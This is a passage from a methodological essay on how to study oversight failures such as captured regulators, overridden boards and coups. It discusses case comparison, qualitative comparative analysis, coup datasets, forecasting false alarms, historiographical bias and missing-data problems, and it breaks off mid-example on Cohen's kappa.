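Because seven defeats led to no revolution and two revolutions followed no defeat, Geddes concluded that the evidence casts doubt on Skocpol's argument. Sekhon replies that it only rules out a deterministic version, in which defeat always leads to revolution or revolution never happens without it. To test whether defeat makes revolution more likely, a researcher has to compare two conditional probabilities:

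*P*(revolution | defeat) and *P*(revolution | no defeat)

The probability of revolution after a defeat is 1 in 8, or 12.5%. To estimate the probability without a defeat, Sekhon divided the years with neither a defeat nor a revolution into 20-year blocks. Counting only the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table gives about 34 blocks and a probability of 2 in 36, or 5.5%. Counting all the countries gives about 67 blocks and a probability of 2.9%. Revolution was therefore two to four times as likely after a defeat.

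This support for Skocpol is fragile because it depends on Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952. If only revolutions within 15 years of a defeat counted, instead of 20, the probability of revolution after defeat would be zero. Collier and Mahoney add that Skocpol had excluded countries with a colonial past, naming Bolivia and Mexico, so the table may be irrelevant to her theory.

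Sekhon warns that even a solid difference in probabilities doesn't prove causation. Weak states may be more likely both to suffer attacks and to have revolutions. Similarly, a weak agency might attract more lobbying and also fail for unrelated reasons.

Seawright, in *Beyond Mill*, argues that comparing two cases can almost never establish a cause. Let *Y*₁,T be the outcome in case 1, where the suspected cause was present, and *Y*₂,C the outcome in case 2, where it was absent. The researcher observes

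*Y*₁,T − *Y*₂,C

but wants to know *Y*₁,T − *Y*₁,C, where *Y*₁,C is what would have happened in case 1 without the suspected cause. The two differences are equal only if *Y*₂,C = *Y*₁,C. For Merrell's drugs, this means that without the reports of nerve damage, the FDA would have treated thalidomide exactly as it treated MER/29. That is doubtful, since Kelsey had already found the thalidomide application inadequate three months before she read about nerve damage.

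Seawright considers four ways to justify the assumption. The differences between cases might average out across large groups, cancel out within each case, be too small to matter, or not exist. Averaging out requires many cases, and he finds the other three implausible for people and institutions. He compares, for example, two conservative American billionaires who share a class, a political culture and many opinions. Their upbringings, home towns and social circles still differ in ways that could explain why one is more open about his politics than the other.

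He nevertheless recommends comparing cases for other purposes. Comparison can sharpen concepts. For example, comparing OpenAI with Uber helps distinguish a board's power from its investors' power. Comparison can also show how widespread a causal process is and suggest why the same cause has different effects in different places. The five decisions, for instance, suggest that evidence of harm matters more where an overseer can stop a product on its own. Researchers would have to test that idea on other cases.

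### What failures alone can test

The methodologists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba wrote in 1994 that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome from studies without contrasting cases. Collier and Mahoney consider this too strong, partly because close study of a few failures may be the best way to start when researchers know little about a subject. Geddes agrees that such studies are good for suggesting causes, though she doesn't think they can test them.

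Failures alone can test one kind of causal claim, that a condition is necessary for oversight to fail. If the claim is true, every failure must have the condition, so a single failure without it disproves the claim. For example, the FAA's approval of MCAS disproves the claim that oversight fails only when an overseer knowingly gives way. Douglas Dion's *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (1998) makes the general argument. To test whether a political crisis must come before every social revolution, Dion would take a random sample of revolutions and look for a crisis before each one. Crises that didn't lead to revolution are irrelevant to this test.

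Necessary conditions are valuable to designers of oversight, because removing one would prevent the failure. But a few failures provide little evidence that a condition is necessary. A condition present in 80% of all failures isn't necessary, yet four failures chosen at random would all have it 41% of the time. With 20 failures, the chance falls to about 1%. These figures assume random selection, whereas researchers tend to study famous failures. An error in coding a case could also make a necessary condition appear absent, leading researchers to reject a true claim.

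A condition can also be necessary but uninformative. In an example from *Analysis of necessity*, a condition is present in 60 cases, and the outcome occurs in 37 of those and nowhere else. The other 23 cases are consistent with the condition being necessary, but they show that it is often present without the outcome.

### How to choose negative cases

Almost any uneventful day at a regulator could count as a negative case, one in which oversight didn't fail, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) proposes selecting only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. A researcher includes a case if at least one suspected cause was present, but leaves it out if something else made the outcome impossible.

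Suppose a researcher wants to know why drug regulators approve unsafe products, and suspects company pressure and a heavy workload. The thalidomide application is a good negative case, because both suspected causes were present and the FDA could have approved the drug. Merrell's American trials of the same drug are not a negative case, because they didn't need the agency's approval, so it could not have wrongly approved them. The researcher would also leave out an application that a well-staffed agency handled without company pressure.

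The choice is harder when causes come in degrees, because someone has to decide how strong a cause must be to count. *Negative Case Selection*, an appendix to a study of government intervention, addresses this problem for two suspected causes, economic nationalism and geopolitical competition. Setting the threshold for each cause at its median, and then at its average, excluded hardly any cases, so the researcher drew four cases at random from those where intervention had been most likely. Researchers using a database of oversight could likewise rank episodes by the pressure on the overseer and sample from the top.

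The appendix plays down the harm from irrelevant cases because they mainly make a real relationship look weaker, but they can also create a false one. For example, if oversight fails at 10 of 20 understaffed agencies and 10 of 20 well-staffed agencies, staffing makes no difference. If a researcher then adds 160 well-staffed agencies that have nothing to regulate, the failure rate for well-staffed agencies drops to 10 in 180, or about 6%, and understaffing looks like a major cause of failure.

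Under the possibility principle, researchers use their suspected causes to decide which cases are relevant, so they may exclude the cases that would have revealed an important cause they overlooked. Larger datasets allow case-control sampling, in which researchers sample failures and non-failures separately and correct for the different sampling rates.

### Qualitative comparative analysis

The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987. It drops two of the assumptions that Lieberson criticised, that an outcome has a single cause and that causes do not interact. As TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis briefing* explains, several combinations of conditions can lead to the same outcome, and a condition can have different effects in different combinations.

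In the basic version, researchers answer yes or no for each condition in each case. They then put cases with identical answers in the same row of a truth table, which has a row for every possible combination of answers. The table below contains 20 invented cases.

| Row | Overseer relies on the party for information | Party has powerful allies | Overseer can stop the activity itself | Cases | Oversight |
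|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Failed |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 3 | Failed |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 4 | Held |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | 2 | Held |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | 0 | Unknown |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | 2 | Failed |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | 3 | Held |
| 8 | No | No | No | 2 | Held |

The researcher simplifies the table by finding two rows that have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, then dropping that condition. Rows 1 and 2 differ only in whether the overseer can stop the activity, so oversight fails when the overseer relies on a party with powerful allies. Rows 2 and 6 differ only in whether the overseer relies on the party, so oversight also fails when the party has powerful allies and the overseer can't stop the activity. Together, these two combinations cover every failure. QCA users call this the conservative solution because it makes no assumption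 about the empty row.

Row 5 describes a well-informed overseer with the power to act, facing a party with powerful allies. If the researcher assumes that oversight would fail there too, every row with powerful allies becomes a failure and the answer simplifies to "powerful allies". This is the parsimonious solution, which lets the software fill empty rows in whatever way gives the simplest answer. Someone designing a strong new regulator would especially want to know what happens in row 5, but neither solution provides evidence about it.

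The number of empty rows grows quickly because each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible combinations. With *k* conditions there are 2ᵏ rows, so three conditions give 8 and the five "prior conditions" in the blank record for oversight failures give 32. Ten conditions give 1,024, and 100 cases would leave 924 of those rows empty even if every case had a different combination.

Using many conditions also makes it easy to find patterns in noise. Suppose coin tosses decide ten conditions and the outcome for each of 20 cases. There is about an 83% chance that all 20 cases will land in different rows. If they do, no two cases can contradict each other, and QCA will find meaningless combinations of conditions that account for every outcome.

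Because the true causes of real events are disputed, researchers who test QCA usually generate artificial data from a known causal rule and check whether QCA recovers that rule. Samuel Lucas and Alisa Szatrowski did so in 2014, found that QCA often gave wrong answers, and advised social scientists not to use it. In 2015 Chris Krogslund, Donghyun Danny Choi and Mathias Poertner tested a version that records the degree to which each condition is present. They reanalysed three published studies and found that small changes in the settings altered the results. In simulations, QCA was also very likely to include randomly generated conditions in its explanations.

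In *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested*, Michael Baumgartner and Alrik Thiem replied that earlier simulations had used faulty standards. They instead counted an answer as correct if all its causal claims were true, even if it left out some causes. The parsimonious solution passed their tests, but the conservative solution failed, as did an intermediate one that fills only the empty rows a researcher finds plausible.

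The invented table helps explain this result. The conservative solution includes reliance as part of a cause, although no two rows that differ only in reliance have different outcomes. The parsimonious solution includes only powerful allies, which do separate failures from successes. But passing the test doesn't guarantee that powerful allies alone are enough to defeat an overseer, even though a designer could easily read that solution this way.

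QCA has no single error rate, because the rate depends on which solution researchers use and what they count as an error. Thomann, Ege and Paustyan (2022) warn in *Approaches to qualitative comparative analysis and good practices* that practice too often lags behind recommended standards.

More cases would fill more rows, and QCA can need many cases to recover even a simple causal rule. But a larger dataset is harder to keep free of coding errors, and QCA can be very sensitive to them. If a coder wrongly entered "yes" for powerful allies in one of the three cases in row 7 of the invented table, that case would move to row 5, where it would appear to show a strong overseer resisting a party with powerful allies. This one wrong answer out of 60 would change the parsimonious solution from "powerful allies" to the two longer combinations.

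## Statistical datasets on coups and political instability

Researchers have been counting coups for at least six decades, so coups are probably the best-recorded kind of oversight failure. A global list of coups also lets them compare the countries and years that had one with all those that didn't, which small comparisons often leave out.

### What counts as a coup

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) contains one of the most widely used lists of coups. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The definition leaves out rebellions, foreign invasions and leaders who seize extra power for themselves. It also leaves out plots, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify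 repression.

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 1,259 alleged coups and looked for historical evidence of each one. They kept 450 and added seven that no earlier list contained. Of the resulting 457 attempts, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They rejected 171 of the alleged coups because they found no evidence that the event had happened, 167 because nobody had openly tried to take power, and 153 because the event was rebel fighting. Most of the rejected events fit the broader definitions the earlier compilers used.

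Powell and Thyne call their seven-day threshold for a successful coup somewhat arbitrary, but it gives every coder the same test. A database of boards would need a similar rule for deciding whether a dismissal succeeded. OpenAI's directors kept Altman out for less than a week, so under a seven-day rule his dismissal would count as a failed attempt.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, defines coups more broadly, covering attempts to overthrow any branch of a national government. Its February 2026 version lists 1,161 events since 1945, made up of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. The Cline Center codes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup", although Powell and Thyne exclude auto-coups.

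*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced Colpus, a dataset that separates coups that replace only the leader from coups that change the whole regime. The paper found that poverty predicts only regime-changing coups, so a researcher who pools the two kinds could underestimate its importance. A reference book by the same three scholars describes 582 coup attempts in 108 countries since the Second World War, according to Library Journal.

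### How far the datasets agree

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compiles its own list of military coups from 1950 to 2017, starting from Powell and Thyne's candidates. The two lists have almost the same total for those years, but the newer one drops 34 of Powell and Thyne's coups and adds 37 others, so about one in seven events on either list is missing from the other. Two teams that didn't start from the same candidates would probably disagree more.

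The table also includes lists by Naunihal Singh and by the Center for Systemic Peace, a research organisation that records plots and rumours as well. The last column comes from *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* (Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers, 2023), which compares seven datasets on three Middle Eastern countries.

| Dataset | Years | Attempts, without plots | Share that succeeded | Successful coups in Syria, 1949–68 |
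|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, updated | 1950–2017 | 475 | 49% | 6 |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 48% | 6 |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 51% | 7 |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950–2017 | 530 | 40% | 7 |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 54% | 11 |

The Colpus dataset lists 12 successful coups in Syria, twice as many as Powell and Thyne's. The Western press covered all 12, so the compilers probably disagreed about which changes of government counted as coups rather than about whether they had happened.

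Compilers of coup datasets often don't know about plots. Ben Hammou and colleagues searched regional newspapers, memoirs and declassified archives, in Arabic as well as English, without first looking at any existing dataset. They found 40 plots in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, whereas the Center for Systemic Peace and the Cline Center had recorded six each. Nine of the 40 were in Saudi Arabia, where neither center had recorded any. Local sources have their own bias, however, because a newspaper close to the regime may report an invented plot as a pretext for a purge. A database of oversight failures would probably miss failures that got little publicity, just as the coup datasets miss plots.

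Agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because compilers rely on the same Western news sources and on one another. The Cline Center's list grew by 161 events between its versions of early 2024 and February 2026, and the Center says 66 of these came from events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from Colpus. Powell and Thyne tested their own list for bias by checking whether the events they couldn't verify clustered in particular regions, and found no significant pattern. Ben Hammou and colleagues, including Powell, later pointed out that this test can't detect a bias that the earlier lists share.

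The lists also change. In August 2026 Powell announced that coming updates would lead to "substantial revisions", so repeating a study with the next version may give different results.

### Leaders who extend their own rule

*Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024) defines an autocoup as an incumbent leader's extension of their time in office beyond the original limit by extra-constitutional means. This includes legal manoeuvres that defeat the purpose of a term limit. In an autocoup, the head of the government escapes control, and the defeated overseers are usually courts, legislatures or voters.

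Zhu found 83 autocoup attempts in 63 countries between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded. The most common method was changing the rules so the leader could run again, which worked in 26 of 37 cases. All ten attempts to abolish term limits succeeded. Zhu's table lists three leaders who refused to accept an election defeat, all of whom failed, but in the accompanying text Zhu counts four such attempts and one success.

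Zhu attributes the high success rate partly to incumbents' control of courts, legislatures and security forces. But the dataset may also miss many failures. If a president drops the idea of a third term after party leaders say they would oppose it, there is no event to code, whereas a failed coup is much harder to overlook.

The definition also leaves out many events that matter for the study of oversight. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress in 1992, but Zhu counts an autocoup only from the following year, when a new constitution allowed him to seek re-election. Someone studying oversight would want to record the dissolution itself, because it removed an overseer. Zhu started from Alexander Baturo and Jakob Tolstrup's list of 279 "incumbent takeovers", in which rulers significantly reduced the constraints on their power. He excluded 229 because the leader hadn't tried to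 stay in office longer. The original list may be the better starting point for a database of overrides.

### Coup-proofing and its costs

Rulers often try to protect themselves from coups by counterbalancing, which means setting up presidential guards, militarised police or other armed forces outside the regular army's command. To test whether this works, Erica De Bruin built a dataset of such forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combines these statistics with 16 case studies.

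De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. However, such rulers don't face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt the following year. In an interview published by Hamilton College, where she teaches, De Bruin explained that new forces can anger regular soldiers and that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

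The yearly risk that a ruler loses power in a coup is

*P*(attempt) × *P*(success | attempt)

In an invented example, a ruler has a 4% chance of facing a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of being overthrown is 2%. A new guard cuts the success rate to 30% but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. The risk rises to 2.4% that year, then falls to 1.2% if resentment of the guard fades and the chance of an attempt returns to 4%. A ruler who is already unpopular with the army may be overthrown before the risk falls.

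According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, 12 of the 16 coup attempts in the case studies failed. De Bruin concludes from these cases that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it harder for the different forces to coordinate. This complicates Singh's account, in which officers mostly join the side they expect to win, because members of a rival force may fight to keep a ruler in power if they would otherwise lose their positions.

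A lower success rate doesn't prove that counterbalancing defeats coups that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts succeed, and new guards then provoke another 30 badly prepared attempts, all of which fail. The success rate drops from 50% to 38%, although the guards haven't stopped any coups. The case studies can help avoid this mistake by showing whether a guard unit fought the plotters.

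It is also uncertain whether counterbalancing causes the rise in coup attempts. A ruler who hears rumours of a coup may create a new guard, and the coup may then come anyway. Failed coups may also change how rulers counterbalance, which is the subject of *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025). Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), wrote that his own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He also wanted to know whether her results on coup success would hold with other measures of success.

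### The Political Instability Task Force

In 1994 the US government set up the State Failure Task Force, at Vice President Al Gore's request, to study which countries were at risk of collapse. The Central Intelligence Agency funded the task force's academic researchers, who later renamed it the Political Instability Task Force. They studied the onset of civil wars, mass killings by governments, and "adverse regime changes", which include sudden moves from democracy to dictatorship but not coups that only replace one dictator with another.

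These events are rare, and collecting good data on every country in every year is expensive. The researchers therefore used case-control sampling, which medical researchers use to study rare diseases. Suppose there are 7,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) and instability begins in 140 of them, or 2%. The researcher keeps all 140 onsets and draws three stable country-years at random for each one, which reduces the sample to 560 country-years.

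The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which relates the probability of an onset, *p*, to features of the country:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

With simple random sampling of onsets and stable years, the coefficients *β*₁, *β*₂ and so on still estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the odds. But *β*₀ is too high, because onsets make up 25% of the sample and only 2% of actual cases. Every predicted probability will be too high unless the researcher corrects *β*₀.

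The Task Force's early model used infant mortality, openness to trade and level of democracy, and it classified about two-thirds of cases correctly. In *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (2001), Gary King and Langche Zeng found that its forecast probabilities were too large, its claims of accuracy exaggerated and its conclusions about causes biased. If *τ* is the true share of onsets and *ȳ* their share of the sample, the correction for the probabilities is

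true odds = sample odds × [*τ*/(1 − *τ*)] ÷ [*ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*)]

If instability occurs in 2% of all cases (*τ*) but 25% of the sample (*ȳ*), an apparent 50% chance of instability becomes 5.8% after correction. King and Zeng still considered the Task Force's data the best available on state failure, and they produced better forecasts from them using other statistical methods.

Jack Goldstone and co-authors published a later version of the model in 2010, covering 1955 to 2003. It had four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination against minorities. Regime type, which they took from an expert-coded index, was the strongest predictor. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy in which rival factions fought over power for their own groups' benefit. The model was more than 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years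 ahead, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable.

Goldstone and his co-authors also tested the model on years they hadn't used to fit it. They ranked countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, and more than four-fifths of the onsets occurred in the highest-ranked fifth. In 2020, Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth and colleagues showed that the model's predictive power peaked in those ten years and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010 and affected several long-stable autocracies, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

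### Why most alarms are false

A model that is 80% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when instability is rare. Suppose instability begins in 2% of country-years, and the model is right 80% of the time both for countries that will become unstable and for those that won't. In 10,000 country-years, it would correctly flag 160 of the 200 onsets and raise 1,960 false alarms.

| | Instability begins | No onset | Total |
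|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 1,960 | 2,120 |
| No alarm | 40 | 7,840 | 7,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 2,120 alarms, about 7.5%, are true. The model wrongly flags a fifth of stable country-years, and there are so many of these that the false alarms far outnumber all the onsets. In a case-control sample with three stable cases for each onset, 57% of the same model's alarms would be true, so anyone who expects the same rate across all country-years will trust the alarms far too much.

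A forecaster who always predicted stability would be right 98% of the time and would miss every onset, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a model's value. In the table, an alarm raises the estimated risk from 2% to 7.5%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.5%. An alarm would therefore justify a cheap response, such as sending an analyst to look more closely at the country, but not cutting off aid, since more than nine in ten of the countries affected would have stayed stable.

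Half the model's alarms would be true only if it correctly classified about 98.4% of stable country-years while still catching 80% of onsets. Anyone using past cases to predict which AI lab's executives will override their board would face the same problem. If overrides are as rare as onsets of instability, a warning of this quality would be a good reason to ask for more documents, but not to dismiss the chief executive.

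### Comparable data for regulators and boards

As of December 2026, no dataset of captured regulators or overridden boards appears to match the coup datasets in scope, although researchers have collected some of the data one would need. In 2018, Jacint Jordana and colleagues described the formal features of about 800 regulatory agencies in more than 100 countries, but did not record whether industry had captured them. In 2021, Richard Gentry and colleagues published a database of why chief executives left large listed American companies between 2000 and 2018. Researchers can use it to count how often boards dismissed chief executives, but not how often directors wanted to and gave up.

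Coup researchers have an advantage over researchers studying boards because they largely agree on which countries existed in a given year and who governed them. A study of boards could use every company on a stock exchange in each year, but this would leave out OpenAI and FTX, which were private. AI labs alone are too few for a statistical estimate, so it would have to include other kinds of company. Five labs followed for ten years give 50 company-years, and if overrides occurred in 2% of them, a researcher would expect to find only one.

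A count of company-years would show how often overrides happen. To learn how often boards lose once they act, a researcher would need a list of every time directors tried to overrule an executive, including attempts that never became public. Board minutes would record some of these attempts, but companies rarely publish them.

For regulators, individual decisions would be a better population to study than whole agencies, as the FDA's handling of Merrell's two drugs suggests. Drug and aircraft regulators keep records of the applications they receive, so a researcher could take every known failure, draw three other applications from the same agency and year for each one, and read all the files in equal detail. This would keep the number of files manageable, but some of the comparison cases would be undiscovered failures. If companies corrupted 2% of decisions and investigators had found a quarter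 of those, about 1.5% of the remaining decisions would be hidden failures.

Such a small share would distort the comparison only slightly. A more serious problem is that most known failures led to disasters, so a model might learn to predict which failures come to light instead of which decisions industry has captured. The researcher also couldn't apply King and Zeng's correction with any confidence, because nobody knows the true share of captured decisions. If that share were 1%, an apparent risk of 50% in the sample would really be about 3%, and if it were 5%, about 14%.

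## How reliably history can be coded

Building a dataset of captured regulators or overridden boards requires turning written accounts into codes such as "failed" or "held". Coders rarely have time to read the original letters and minutes for every case, so they mostly rely on histories and official inquiries. These sources often disagree and leave gaps, and their authors usually knew the outcome when they wrote.

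### Choosing among historians

Coders could classify Japan's loss of control over the Kwantung Army in 1931 differently depending on which serious scholarship they followed. A coder who followed the war crimes tribunal would code it as an "override", while one who followed James Crowley's view that officers and civilian leaders shared the same broad aims might code it as "mixed".

Lustick warned in *History, Historiography, and Political Science* (1996) that even honest social scientists are likely to be drawn to accounts that fit their theories. A historian who shares a researcher's assumptions will stress the same events and use similar concepts, so that historian's book will seem clearer and more convincing than other accounts. Data coded from the book will then appear to confirm a theory whose assumptions had already shaped it.

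Lustick proposed four remedies:

- Choose one school of historians, say so, and keep to it.
- Explain why historians disagree, instead of treating the disagreement as a nuisance.
- Rely on claims that historians from rival schools accept.
- State which accounts you set aside and why.

The third remedy works well for some facts about Manchuria. Historians don't dispute that troops from Korea crossed the border before the emperor had approved it. They disagree more about whether the cabinet really wanted the troops to stop, so a coder would need one of the other remedies for that entry.

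In *The Ulysses Principle*, Møller and Skaaning (2021) offer three criteria for judging a historical source: whether its concepts match the researcher's, what theory its author started from, and whether its evidence is up to date. The title refers to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Researchers similarly commit to rules before they know which sources would help their argument.

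Møller later conceded that such rules are hard to enforce. In Møller (2019), in *Feet of Clay?*, he points out that both Lustick's remedies and his own criteria with Skaaning require detailed knowledge of what historians have written, which journal editors and reviewers normally lack. He doesn't think that asking historians to review the work would solve this, because they would be too critical of any attempt to generalise and might reject interpretations from rival schools. He suggests four simpler questions:

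1. Do the factual claims rest mainly on historians' work, and not on other social scientists'?
2. Are the sources fairly recent?
3. Does the author acknowledge that historians disagree, and try to decide between them?
4. Does the author give page numbers?

Møller applied these questions to a 2015 article by Alexander Salter, which argued that medieval Western Europe had something like a "shareholder state", where political power was bundled with property rights. Salter cited six authorities for this, but only two were historians. Both historians' books were old, and Salter gave no page numbers for his historical claims.

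The first question fits recent oversight failures poorly, because the fullest account often comes from an official inquiry. An inquiry can have its own theory, as the Tokyo tribunal did when it tried Japan's leaders for conspiracy. A coder should therefore ask what an inquiry's members set out to prove, as Møller and Skaaning would ask of a historian.

In *The Problem of History Revisited*, a Broadstreet blog post summarising his rules, Møller adds that researchers should prefer specific concepts to broad ones. Historians once described both medieval Europe and ancient China as feudal, then dropped the label for China, and some dropped it for Europe too. "Regulatory capture" is similarly broad. Coders would probably agree more easily on whether an agency withdrew an order after a company complained. Møller admits he still struggles to follow his own advice, partly because his profession rewards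 clear findings more than admissions of uncertainty.

### Knowing how the story ends

A coder who knows that an overseer failed may notice only the evidence that pointed towards failure. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this tendency, called hindsight bias, in experiments published in 1975. He gave people descriptions of historical events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the events had ended. They rated the reported ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told it did, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it.

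Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019) argue in *Bound to Happen* that historians often imply more certainty about causes than the evidence justifies, because they write with hindsight. Coders who rely on these historians will often record causes with too much certainty as well.

In *Reading History Forward*, Møller (2020) describes how knowledge of later events can distort research on the origins of institutions. In some countries, trade unions run the unemployment insurance, which is called the Ghent system. Researchers saw in data from after 1960 that these countries had higher union membership, and inferred that left-wing parties had created the system. Rasmussen and Pontusson later collected data going back to 1900. They found that the Ghent system had not raised membership by itself, and that the later effect came from growing state subsidies after 1945. Before the Second World War, Social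 Liberal parties had favoured the system, while Social Democrats normally preferred state-run insurance.

Medieval parliaments provide a closer parallel to oversight. Rulers originally summoned these assemblies when it suited them, to help them exercise power. Nobles, clergy and townspeople began using them to hold rulers back only later. Many social scientists nevertheless defined early parliaments as institutions of constraint, because later ones constrained kings, and looked for the balance of power that had produced them. Someone who coded an early parliament as an overseer would record a duty it did not yet have, and might then count its obedience to the king as an oversight failure.

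Møller recommends reading historians with an open mind before testing any theory, looking for explanations as well as facts. A database could add a stricter safeguard by splitting the coding between two people. One would record the prior conditions, such as overload or urgency, using only documents from before the decision, and the other would record the outcome. For the 737 MAX, the first coder would see Boeing's request to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing about the crashes. This would be hard to arrange for famous cases, because any coder who recognised the aircraft would know about the crashes.

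### Missing records and the Seshat dispute

Coders also have to decide what to enter when the records don't mention something. Researchers at Seshat, a databank that codes features of past societies, had to retract a prominent paper because of how they had handled such gaps.

The paper tested the Big Gods hypothesis, the idea that belief in gods who punish people for wronging one another helped strangers cooperate, which allowed large and complex societies to develop. If this is true, social complexity should have grown faster after such gods appeared.

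In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019), Whitehouse, François and colleagues coded 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They combined 51 measures of social complexity into a single score from 0 (least complex) to 1 (most complex). In the 12 regions where they could compare complexity before and after moralizing gods appeared, it had grown more than five times as fast before. In ten of these regions, the gods appeared within a century of the score passing 0.6, corresponding to a population of roughly one million. They concluded that moralizing gods did not cause complex societies to arise, but might have helped to sustain them.

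*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the data and computer code behind the original analysis. Seshat's coders had marked 490 of the 801 entries on moralizing gods, or 61%, as unknown or suspected unknown. The analysis had converted all of these to "absent", and the original paper did not report this. The data for the 12 key regions contained only one known absence before the first known appearance of moralizing gods, and it was in China's middle Yellow River valley. In the other 11 regions, the entries went straight from "unknown" to "present".

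The conversion favoured the paper's conclusion because most of the unknown entries came from smaller societies, which often had no writing. In Hawaii, for example, moralizing gods first appear in the data when Europeans arrived and wrote down local beliefs, although the islanders had probably held such beliefs long before. Whitehouse and colleagues had considered this possibility and noted that writing came before moralizing gods in nine of the 12 regions, by an average of 400 years. This only partly answers the concern, because early scribes may have had little reason to write about morality.

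When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown entries, moralizing gods became likely at much lower levels of complexity. Their model estimated that the gods first appeared, on average, about 960 years before the first record of them. In a separate test, they moved each first appearance a century earlier, which reversed the original result, with complexity growing faster after the gods appeared than before.

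The reanalysis shows that the data could not support the published conclusion, but it is weaker evidence for the opposite one. In three regions, an empire's conquest had raised the recorded population from a few thousand to between 18 and 22 million within a century, just before the gods' first appearance. Moving the appearance back by 100 years counts that jump as growth after the gods appeared instead of before. When Beheim and colleagues excluded the six regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought the gods, they found no significant difference in growth before and after, even with the 100-year shift. In the remaining regions, the result reversed only when they moved the dates back by 300 years.

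The critics also had a stake in the outcome. They included Ara Norenzayan, a leading proponent of the Big Gods hypothesis, and six people involved in a different database of religious history.

One of the original researchers first replied, in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, that the critics had mishandled cases where complex societies spread moralizing gods through conquest or diffusion. But the team retracted the original paper in 2021 after its own reanalysis weakened the conclusions (Retraction Watch, 2021). The researchers accepted that they should have labelled many entries "absent" or "inferred absent" in the data, instead of converting unknowns to absences during the analysis.

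Whitehouse, François and colleagues then expanded and recoded the data. Their 2021 paper, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reported that the largest increases in complexity still came before moralizing gods. Critics objected that the code "inferred absent" was just a new name for missing data. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Big Gods and big science*, answered that a review board had made every coding decision after consulting an expert, and that the team had published 210 pages of historical narratives and 219 pages of tables to justify the codes.

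Some of the examples show care. For the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BCE, the board inferred that religion was not mainly concerned with morality, because no known polytheistic religion in pre-Christian Europe was. It also inferred that people there believed gods punished individual wrongdoers, because related cultures had similar oaths that called on the gods to punish oath-breakers. It coded the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta as "unknown" because there was too little evidence to infer anything.

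Readers can now challenge each inference, which was impossible when the decision was automated in a line of code. But the statistics can make an inference from neighbouring or later cultures look like a new observation. The researchers also recoded the data after learning which codes their original conclusion depended on.

Researchers can check for this problem before publication with a short calculation. Suppose that in 100 regulatory decisions, oversight failed in 20, held in 30 and left no usable record in 50. Counting the undocumented decisions as successes gives a failure rate of 20%, and leaving them out gives 40%. The true rate could be from 20% to 70%. Researchers should report that range, then give reasons for narrowing it.

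How much missing records distort a database depends on why they are missing. Cirone and Spirling, in *Turning History into Data*, distinguish accidental losses, such as the fire that burned the 1890 US census, from gaps that reflect weak government or deliberate omission. If a fire destroyed an agency's files at random, the surviving decisions would be a fair sample, but if officials avoided taking notes when they met companies, records would be missing most often where capture was most likely. Ignoring those gaps would make the agency look better than it was.

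### Measuring agreement between coders

The simplest measure of coder agreement is the share of cases to which two people give the same code, but some of those matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two coders each label 70 of 100 cases "captured" and agree on 80 cases.

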